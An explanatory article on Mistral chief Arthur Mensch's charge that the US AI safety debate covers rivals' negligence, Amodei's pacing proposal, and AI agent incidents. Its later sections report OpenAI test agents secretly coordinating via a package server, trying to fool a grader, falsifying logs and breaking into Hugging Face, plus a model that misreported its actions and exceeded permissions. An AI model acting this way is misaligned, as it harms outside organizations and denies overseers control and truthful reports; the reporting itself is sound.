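# Arthur Mensch's charge that the US AI safety debate is "a cover for the negligence" of Mistral's rivals

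## What Mensch said

On 29 September 2026 Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, told the business news channel CNBC that the US debate over AI safety "has been a cover for the negligence of some ...". He was talking about a month in which prominent people in the American industry had warned that AI was advancing too fast. In his view, the problem was how some companies had handled their systems.

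Annette Weisbach interviewed Mensch for CNBC. The remark also reached many readers through the technology site The Next Web, which ran *A cover for the negligence* (Constantin, 2026) on the morning of 30 September. That article credits the interview to Weisbach and CNBC. International Business Times' *Mistral CEO Takes Aim at OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), published the evening before, drew on the same interview.

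### Mistral and its American rivals

Mensch is 34, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). He graduated from the École Polytechnique, a French engineering school, which profiled him in *Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral, acting as a big brother* (2026). He and his co-founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, and started Mistral in Paris in 2023. Mistral trains its own AI models and builds custom tools on them for individual companies. It has a reputation as Europe's leading model developer, and the French state holds an indirect stake in it, according to eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026).

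OpenAI, the San Francisco company led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, also in San Francisco, makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and one of them, Dario Amodei, runs it. Both companies are far bigger than Mistral. *Empresa de IA Mistral critica atores que buscam 'fortalecer sua posição'* (2026), a story by the news agency AFP published in Estado de Minas, reports that by mid-September each had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public for the first time, hoping for a valuation near $1 trillion. OpenAI had already postponed its sale by then, citing concerns about AI safety.

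Both American companies build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Mistral wants to compete at that level but, by Mensch's own account, is still some way behind.

### Agents, containment and monitoring

The interview focused on AI agents. An agent is an AI model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that it uses to carry out tasks in many steps. The user sets a goal, and the model chooses a first step, perhaps a search or a typed command. The software around the model executes that step and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next one. This loop can run for hours, and no programmer writes the sequence in advance. An agent that can only read a calendar can do little harm, but nobody can list beforehand everything the same model might do with a browser, a store of passwords and an open internet connection.

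Containment means technical limits on what an agent can reach. A company might run the agent on an isolated computer with no internet access, or let an agent that answers customers' letters read the order records but not change them. Monitoring means recording and checking what an agent does, so that people can notice and stop unwanted actions. In principle, each makes up for weaknesses in the other, because limits on access still hold when nobody is watching, and monitoring may catch an agent misusing access it legitimately has.

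In a statement to AFP on 15 September, two weeks before the interview, Mistral had already named three requirements for using a model safely: suitable computing infrastructure, proper supervision and a strict separation of access rights. Infrastructure and access rights are mostly matters of containment, and supervision of monitoring.

### The remarks in order

Most retellings of Mensch's sentence about negligence add to it. He spoke of "the debate that we've seen in the U.S."; reporters added the word "safety", though he almost certainly meant the safety debate. In that sentence he gave no example of negligence and did not say how much care would have been enough. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would take in the circumstances, whether or not anyone wanted harm.

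"Cover" is more ambiguous. It can mean that companies talk about distant dangers to keep people from looking at their mistakes, or only that the talk draws attention away, whatever the speakers intend. Mensch's phrasing fits either. International Business Times came closer to the first meaning when it wrote of a debate "being used to obscure failures". Its headline also turned "debate" into "warnings", which changes the claim, because a debate includes the people who reject the warnings. One of them is David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council of advisers on science and technology, whom Constantin quotes telling technology companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". Sacks was attacking the companies' motives, while Mensch's charge of negligence concerns what they did or failed to do, which evidence about incidents can do more to settle.

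He then turned to agents. With "a lot of tools", he said, these systems become "very dynamic" and can "do things that you do not expect". Mensch thus acknowledges the hazard, but he attributes it to combining a model with tools, which is a matter of how people deploy the model. In the quoted remarks, he said nothing about models pursuing aims of their own. In its statement of 15 September, Mistral likewise conceded that models become powerful actors once they have some freedom to act and access to tools.

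Mensch's advice to companies is reported only in paraphrase. Constantin writes that he said companies need systems able to contain AI agents, and International Business Times reports that he urged companies to concentrate on systems for "containing and monitoring" them. Both summaries are probably fair, because they closely match Mistral's earlier statement, but the phrase "containing and monitoring" is the reporter's.

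Mensch added, in Constantin's paraphrase, that Mistral gives its business customers systems for monitoring their agents. That claim doesn't cover how Mistral monitors the agents it runs and tests itself, and a comparison with its rivals would have to start there.

Mensch said that the lead of the US laboratories is "not extremely large" and that he expected Mistral's next-generation model to close the gap "very significantly". He may have meant Mistral Large 4, which the company launched a week later, on 6 October. Journal du Geek's *Le grand coup de Mistral* (2026), published the day after the interview, likewise promised in its headline a new French AI that should at last shake up the American competition. Two days after the launch of Large 4, according to Journal du Net, Mensch told the radio station France Inter that Mistral was only months from catching up with the American giants.

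Finally, Mensch said Mistral had been raising capital to buy more compute, the processing power used for training, in order "to train bigger and more powerful models". Constantin also relays CNBC's report that Mistral has no plans to slow the development of its advanced models, though this is CNBC's statement and not a quotation from Mensch.

### Which competitors

Mensch names no company or incident in the remarks that The Next Web and International Business Times quote from the interview, referring only to "some of our competitors". International Business Times named OpenAI and Anthropic in its headline, and both names also appear in the web address of CNBC's article, so the identification probably began with CNBC. The French developers' site Developpez.com extended the charge to the world's big AI companies in general, under the headline *Arthur Mensch, PDG de Mistral AI, accuse les grandes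 entreprises mondiales*.

OpenAI and Anthropic are still the most likely targets. They had disclosed or faced reports of agents breaking into outside systems, and they were central to the American debate about slowing down. Mensch had already accused American rivals of "marketing de la peur", or fear marketing, in June, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). But this is an inference, and "some" implies that he would exempt others. Google DeepMind, for instance, is a US-owned competitor that took part in the same debate, and nothing he said to CNBC shows whether he would exempt it.

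The statement of 15 September also names no rivals, but it comes closer to naming events. Mistral warned that the negligent deployment of AI agents had already had serious consequences "in recent months", according to a Portuguese version of AFP's story. It also accused "some actors" of promoting regulation designed to favour them over their competitors. The French version, Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026), describes them as seeking "à renforcer leur position de marché" (to strengthen their market position). The company had thus written of negligence two weeks before Mensch spoke of it on CNBC, so his choice of word was not a slip. The quoted parts of that interview do not repeat the complaint about market power.

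### September 2026

The interview came at the end of a crowded month.

- Before the interview, on a day in September: a researcher resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives".
- After that resignation: Amodei called on the laboratories to slow the pace at which they improve their models.
- Earlier in the month: OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, as Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, recalled.
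- 8 September: Mistral announced that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion, a record for a European technology company according to Baba Aissa (2026), in *Mistral lève 3 milliards d'euros pour imposer l'IA souveraine*; Samsung led the round, as reported in Euronews' *Mistral AI lève un montant record de 3 milliards d'euros* (2026).
- 14 September: Mensch wrote on X that companies should not slow down in building their own AI models and systems, and that there would then be no apocalypse for them.
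- 15 September: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind announced that they were working on a body to oversee AI risks, and AFP published Mistral's statement about negligent deployment.
- 23 September: the UN Security Council met on artificial intelligence with Altman present, according to Ha (2026), in *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns*.
- 24 September: news outlets reported the Australian government's disclosure that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare statistics website.
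- 28 September: OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported.
- 29 September: Mensch spoke to CNBC.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) dates the Australian break-in to June. Constantin mistakenly places it in September, which is when it was disclosed. The delay matters for a charge of negligence because Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to Altman about how late OpenAI had told his government, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

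OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of the interview, which counts somewhat against Mensch's charge of negligence. A company that tests a model, dislikes the results and withholds it is taking some care. But the reported results were the kind he was warning about. Gangwar wrote that in OpenAI's internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

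### The four claims in the charge

Mensch's remarks amount to four claims, and he gave them unequal support.

1. Some of Mistral's competitors were negligent. Mensch said this in so many words, without naming the competitors or the failures.
2. The American safety debate covers up that negligence. This too is in the quoted sentence, which does not explain how the covering works or whether anyone intends it.
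3. The remedy is to contain and monitor agents. The interview supplies this in paraphrase, and Mistral's statement of 15 September backs it up.
4. No slowdown is needed. This is the least direct of the four. Mistral's plan to train bigger models shows what the company will do, and a company can decline to slow down for commercial reasons alone. The post of 14 September comes nearer to a general view.

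The second claim depends on the first, since there must be negligence for the debate to cover. But the first could be true and the second false, because a company can be careless with its agents and still sincere in its warnings. The third claim also does not imply the fourth. A laboratory could want both better containment and a slower pace, because building reliable limits takes time. To get from the third claim to the fourth, Mensch needs the further premise that containment and monitoring can keep up with models as they grow more capable, and he does not argue for it in his quoted remarks to CNBC.

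## The American proposal to slow down AI development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published online on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued that laboratories must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Mensch spoke to CNBC seventeen days later, and the debate he dismissed was largely about this proposal.

### A resignation at Anthropic

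The subject had reached a wide public a few days before the essay, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC11, dates the post to Tuesday 8 September and reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) dates it to the Monday.

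Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly." He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilization, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly as they would. This is close to a charge of negligence, and it came from within the debate that Mensch called a cover for negligence. But Coxon attributed the problem to the race, whereas Mensch objected to how companies handled their systems.

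Two people who still worked at Anthropic partly agreed with Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, the study of how to make a model's aims match what people want, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there and was speaking for himself, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgment, but not an unusual one. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 10 percent chance that losing control of advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe.

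Employees of frontier AI laboratories had also asked for something like Amodei's proposal before he made it. In July, more than 1,300 of them, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

### Amodei's two reasons

Amodei's first reason is that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems are doing more of the work of building the next generation. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, each generation of models speeds up the research that produces the next. He fears that, left unchecked, it could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. If he is right, Mensch's remedy gets harder to apply with each generation, because engineers would have less time to find out what a new model can do before they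 had to contain the next one.

His other reason is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July, in which OpenAI agents under test broke into another company's systems. Amodei describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but argues that a more capable swarm with a similar degree of misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. In 6 to 12 months, he says, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

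Amodei presents this forecast as a worry rather than a calculation. It assumes that capabilities keep accelerating and that alignment improves little in the meantime. The period he named begins in March 2027, so the forecast cannot be checked yet.

Amodei also writes that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should behave as if this incident had happened to it. Mensch may well have had the same events in mind. If so, he reads them as a sign that certain companies were careless, while Amodei reads them as a sign that the technology is moving too fast for everyone. Both can be true, because haste is a common cause of carelessness and a careless company is more dangerous when its models are stronger.

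### What pacing means

Amodei defines pacing as companies taking adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. He calls this building AI at a "balanced rate" and says that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The definition contains no number, such as a maximum rate of improvement or a minimum interval between models. A company could claim to satisfy it while moving quite fast, so much depends on who the evaluators are.

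The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization, had already called for a slowdown in 2023, in an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of giant models. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because nobody could have said what to do with it. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and looking for alignment problems in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show the behavior researchers need to study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if laboratories spend the time on alignment.

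That proviso matters because Amodei himself thinks delay has downsides. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he doesn't want authoritarian governments to build powerful AI first. A slowdown that produced no safety research would postpone the benefits for little gain.

### The three steps

The plan begins with embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with lasting, employee-like access to an AI company. Amodei gives METR, an organization that tests AI models, as an example of a possible evaluator. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Without them, outsiders would have to take a company's word that it was pacing its development. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally and immediately. Its evaluators get desks,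 badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a good objection, because an evaluator working at a company's invitation can't fine the company or stop a training run. But the right to publish gives evaluators some leverage, since a company preparing to sell shares has reason to fear a damaging report.

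In the next step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to what Amodei calls "unchecked AI progress". A company that slowed down alone would risk letting a less careful rival take the lead. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic has gone back and forth on whether slowing down alone is worthwhile.

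Competition law is another obstacle. Antitrust rules exist partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and an agreement to improve models more slowly looks much like that, whatever its purpose. Amodei therefore wants the US government to grant a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. Governments would only have to permit the talks, not join them. By the end of September, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceX of illegally agreeing to slow down.

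In the last step, the United States and other democracies would coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Amodei acknowledges that it would be hard to verify whether those governments were complying. He says the steps need not come strictly in order and that some may prove much harder than others.

On the day the essay came out, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and include the power to block the most advanced ones if they prove unsafe. She also wanted the government to stop sales of the most advanced chips to adversaries such as China.

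### What Altman and Musk endorsed

Sam Altman replied on X within hours. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, adding that OpenAI had been discussing the subject in recent weeks. In the same reply, he called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea", promised that OpenAI would "do the same", and said that more details would follow soon (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

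Altman accepted the general aim and made one specific promise, to match Anthropic on evaluators. He didn't mention a waiver, common limits on progress or talks with authoritarian governments, and he gave no date.

Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, replied only, "Dario is right." He did not say which part was right or make any commitment. Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data center capacity. Headlines about rival chief executives agreeing to slow down were accurate about the sentiment, but the only new commitment in the two replies was OpenAI's on evaluators.

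President Donald Trump rejected the idea while visiting Ireland, arguing that it would give China an advantage, according to Grech (2026) in *Dario Is Right*. On 14 September he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, Mensch posted on X telling companies not to slow down. Mensch's view on pace therefore had powerful support in the American debate, most prominently from Trump, whose permission Amodei's plan needed.

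### The cancelled model

OpenAI's decision on 28 September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was the closest thing to pacing that month, and the company gave fairly precise reasons for it. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

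Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse at honesty and at what OpenAI calls scope authorization. It did not always tell users truthfully which actions it had or hadn't taken. It would also push ahead with a task without asking permission, and it sometimes used external tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

Ha quotes a statement in which Jain described a trade-off behind these faults. Users find little use for a model that stops at every obstacle, which the company calls lazy, but a model that never stops may go beyond what the user allowed. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness but fallen short on staying within its permissions, which suggests that the two qualities do not always improve together. The limits on access that Mensch favors could restrain a model that tries to use tools without permission, but they would not have prevented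 the dishonest reports.

For OpenAI, giving up the launch meant losing money and prestige, but the company did not say that it would build less capable models afterwards. According to Zeff, it would concentrate instead on the safety of future models that it expected to be more capable still, and it told Ha that others would soon be ready. In August OpenAI had said it would slow the development of Astra over cybersecurity concerns, yet it later told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a significantly more powerful model. Withholding a release protects the public from the withheld model but does little about the danger that worries Amodei most, because the agents in the Hugging Face incident were still being tested inside the company.

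### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the day of Mensch's interview, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six companies signed and that the accord is voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia at the meeting. Amodei himself attended, and Greg Brockman represented OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. The American Presidency Project, an archive at the University of California, Santa Barbara, has the text.

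The signatories agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, external audits and scrutiny by company boards. Amodei later wrote that the Accord advocated steps across the industry similar to his embedded evaluators. If he is right, that would be a considerable success for him, little more than two weeks after Trump had called his premise a conspiracy. But the four layers do not include the slowdown that gave his plan its name, since none of them limits how fast a company improves its models.

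The White House issued an executive order alongside the Accord. The vice president said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). However, Open Magazine wrote that the White House was weighing whether to turn the framework into binding regulation.

### The second essay

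In November Amodei returned to the subject. By the time of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), embedded evaluators had begun work with Anthropic, so the company had started to carry out the one promise that depended on nobody else. He now asked for a law, and outlined five principles for it:

1. Requirements that companies assess the risks of their models.
2. Testing and auditing.
3. Embedded evaluators.
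4. Speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement", presumably the point at which AI systems build their successors with little or no human work.
5. Pacing the frontier of AI.

Legislation would solve a problem that the September plan had left to a waiver, because companies wouldn't have to agree on a limit among themselves if the law imposed the same one on all of them. A company that obeyed also wouldn't need to fear losing ground to a domestic rival that didn't. To deal with foreign rivals, which would remain a difficulty, Amodei would keep restricting exports to China while seeking cooperation with it on safety. He also welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

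He still firmly opposed a stop, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He wrote that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it": how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

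Mensch could agree with nearly all of that. If the danger comes from how companies build and handle their models, then a company that handles them badly is at fault, and better practice is the solution. Amodei adds that good practice takes more time than the present pace allows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disputes what he describes as a belief that operational excellence, with moderate caution, can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Both men share this belief, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts that this will hold for superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

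### What is binding and what is voluntary

None of the five principles had become federal law by early December 2026. Anthropic's work with evaluators and Altman's promise to match it are voluntary. Amodei writes that Anthropic has taken other first steps towards following his framework and hopes to formalize them over time. The president and the companies have signed the Accord, but it creates no legally binding rules, Kanchwala reported in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure.

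State law goes a little further. Amodei's principle on risk assessment overlaps with SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, leaving states free to be stricter in most areas.

People can also already sue American companies under tort law for harm, including harm caused by negligence. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that an AI company should be liable when its lack of "reasonable care" leads to harm, and that obeying a new AI law should not protect it from such claims. He has thus publicly asked for his own company to remain liable for negligence, which is what Mensch accuses "some" of Mistral's competitors of.

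## The incidents that could count as negligence

By the end of September 2026, four of Mistral's American competitors had admitted that their AI models had broken into other organizations' computers. OpenAI was the first to do so, in July, followed by Anthropic, Meta and Google. These cases are the obvious candidates for the negligence Mensch had in mind.

Most of the incidents happened during cybersecurity tests. Before a company releases a model, it tests how well the model can hack by having it attack a practice target inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The company switches off safeguards that normally block hacking so that it can measure the most the model can do. The sandbox is then the main barrier between a model told to attack and the internet. In its statement of 15 September, Mistral complained of the negligent deployment of agents. The word "deployment" fits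 these cases loosely, since the models under test were not working for customers.

### What OpenAI was testing

The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident is the best documented of these cases and probably the most serious. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Two reports on the incident came out on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. The other is a technical report by OpenAI that also covers the company's own systems and how its staff responded.

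OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each agent was given a target program with a known weakness and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof that it had broken in. The instructions stated that no other route would count. The agents worked in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package server, which ran a product made by the company JFrog.

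On 7 July, OpenAI's researchers began launching tens of thousands of these agents and let many of them run for days. About 95 percent of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, without its usual safeguards.

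ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken in the intended way, because the known weakness can't be turned into a working attack. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Nobody had included impossible tasks on purpose, but OpenAI ran them with a model that rarely gave up and allowed it enough time to look for other ways to pass.

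### What the agents did instead

On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task noticed that others were using the same package server and left a message there asking for help. The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate. Within hours more than 50 had joined, and by 13 July they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. Some agents became coordinators and handed out work. Others gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group.

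The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. But from reading the research paper on ExploitGym, they had concluded that an automated grader would check how they got each flag. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for a way to fool this grader. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up any such check, so an agent could have cheated successfully by submitting its answer.

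That search led the agents to Hugging Face. They reached the public internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package server's software and found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left exposed online. On 11 July, they broke into the company's production systems.

OpenAI and METR describe the agents' motive differently. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had gone after the test's solutions. METR thinks that most of them were trying to learn how the grader worked. It had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The model classified about 60 as mainly interested in the grader and about 30 as mainly after solutions or records of other agents' attempts, but METR had no time to check these classifications closely. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test, and the damage to Hugging Face was a side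 effect.

METR read the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do next. Many agents acknowledged there that the attack was not part of their task. One gave this reason for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that the activity was malicious and did not take part. METR found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

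At least 20 percent of the agents whose records METR examined showed clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7 percent managed it in small trials. The aim was nearly always to deceive the automated grader. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people, though it could not rule out stronger cases.

OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. But METR found falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. It seems that either the graders and monitors use a different record or OpenAI missed these entries.

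### How many agents took part

Of the tens of thousands of agents under test, METR counts roughly 1,200 on the message board, and roughly 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. Secondary accounts differ between that figure and about 530, which is too low. OpenAI's report gives no total.

The lower figure, 533, counts only the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. METR selected this group to measure how readily agents joined. Over 90 percent of them joined quickly, some perhaps only briefly. The figure leaves out agents that found the board later and also joined the attack.

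Seven hundred agents were a small share of those OpenAI launched, but nearly every agent active on the board took part once the attack was under way. Access to the board seems to have mattered more than differences between agents, so OpenAI's earlier failure to block this kind of communication is important.

The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) gives the right number of attackers but the wrong length for the attack, six days. The agents were active on the board for roughly that long, but the break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July.

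### The warning signs at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents had been misusing an earlier installation of the package server since the spring. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't get and left a note on the server asking other agents for it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet. OpenAI writes that around this time one of its teams observed an agent using the message board and also observed cases of forbidden internet access.

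Also on 26 May, OpenAI agents in an unrelated research run used exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face through other people's accounts. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July break-in, but it was an early case of its agents using a stranger's account on the site that others later attacked.

The clearest warning came a month later. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to the test and found that agents were using the server as a message board and to move through the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasized this decision.

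The agents carried on for another week, until the volume of their activity knocked the server out on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage found that the server had an administrator account nobody at OpenAI had authorized. This time the company took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, set up a fresh installation, blocked the weak points it had found and reported the flaw to JFrog. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were on the public internet again shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July.

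OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know of the message board at that time or see why it mattered. But responders had identified a message board on 27 June, and a different team had seen one in May. The failure to get this information to those leaders looks more like carelessness than the escape does, because the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software.

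OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. In its defense, it had never seen hundreds of agents organize themselves, and it calls this the first known case of a group of agents mounting an unauthorized attack. A message board on a package server may have looked like a curiosity in May, but it was harder to dismiss as one on 27 June, when the agents were also using the server to move through OpenAI's network.

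The attack on Hugging Face did not alert OpenAI either. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced that an unknown attacker had broken in, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's tests were still running. On 19 July, agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and access credentials. Staff stopped the test in response to a monitoring alert about unusual activity there. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and the two companies realized they were investigating the same incident.

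### Damage and disclosure

Hugging Face had detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and locked the agents out by 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company could not tell who had launched it or which model the agents ran on. It had already reported the break-in to law enforcement.

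By OpenAI's account, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's website. They gained administrator-level access to part of its computing infrastructure, took credentials for several internal services, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but the change never went into the product. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists, and it recommended that users replace their access tokens.

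On 28 July, OpenAI added to its original statement that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They had only read the contents of two accounts, and had used the other two to store data or relay their traffic. A few more accounts had been affected in separate tests.

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, a day after making the connection and five days after Hugging Face's announcement. That was quick, but the first statement was incomplete. It described an escape from a "highly isolated environment" without mentioning that agents had taken over the package server in June or that OpenAI had restarted the tests after an outage. More details came out over the following weeks. On 28 July, Reuters was first to report that the cloud company Modal Labs said OpenAI's agent had accessed its systems (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI later specified in its report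 that the agents had broken into a customer's application hosted by Modal, and quoted Modal as saying that its platform was not compromised. OpenAI's researchers described the message board at a security conference on 5 August. When the technical report appeared three weeks later, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still found things that OpenAI had not disclosed.

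### The limits of the outside investigation

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They concentrated on events from 7 to 13 July, within a wider period that OpenAI had set, starting on 26 June. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions about the agents' behavior. The scope excluded the misuse of the server in May, the takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident.

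The investigation therefore gives strong evidence about what the agents did but little about negligence, because the account of what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company did hire outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, and much of what it admits is embarrassing, which makes the account more credible. But METR did not check whether there were other warnings.

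Even the evidence on the agents' behavior has weaknesses. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read them. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could have misled the investigators without their noticing. METR also could not run the research model that had driven the attack.

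OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, apart from the redactions it marks, OpenAI withheld nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It acknowledges that, while editing, it was conscious of not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

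The participation figures are better supported than the findings on motive. METR had the messages themselves and could trace a sample of them to the agents that wrote them. It estimates that its transcripts cover a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

### Anthropic's four break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and by the next day had found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. Two of the affected organizations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and it was still trying to reach the third.

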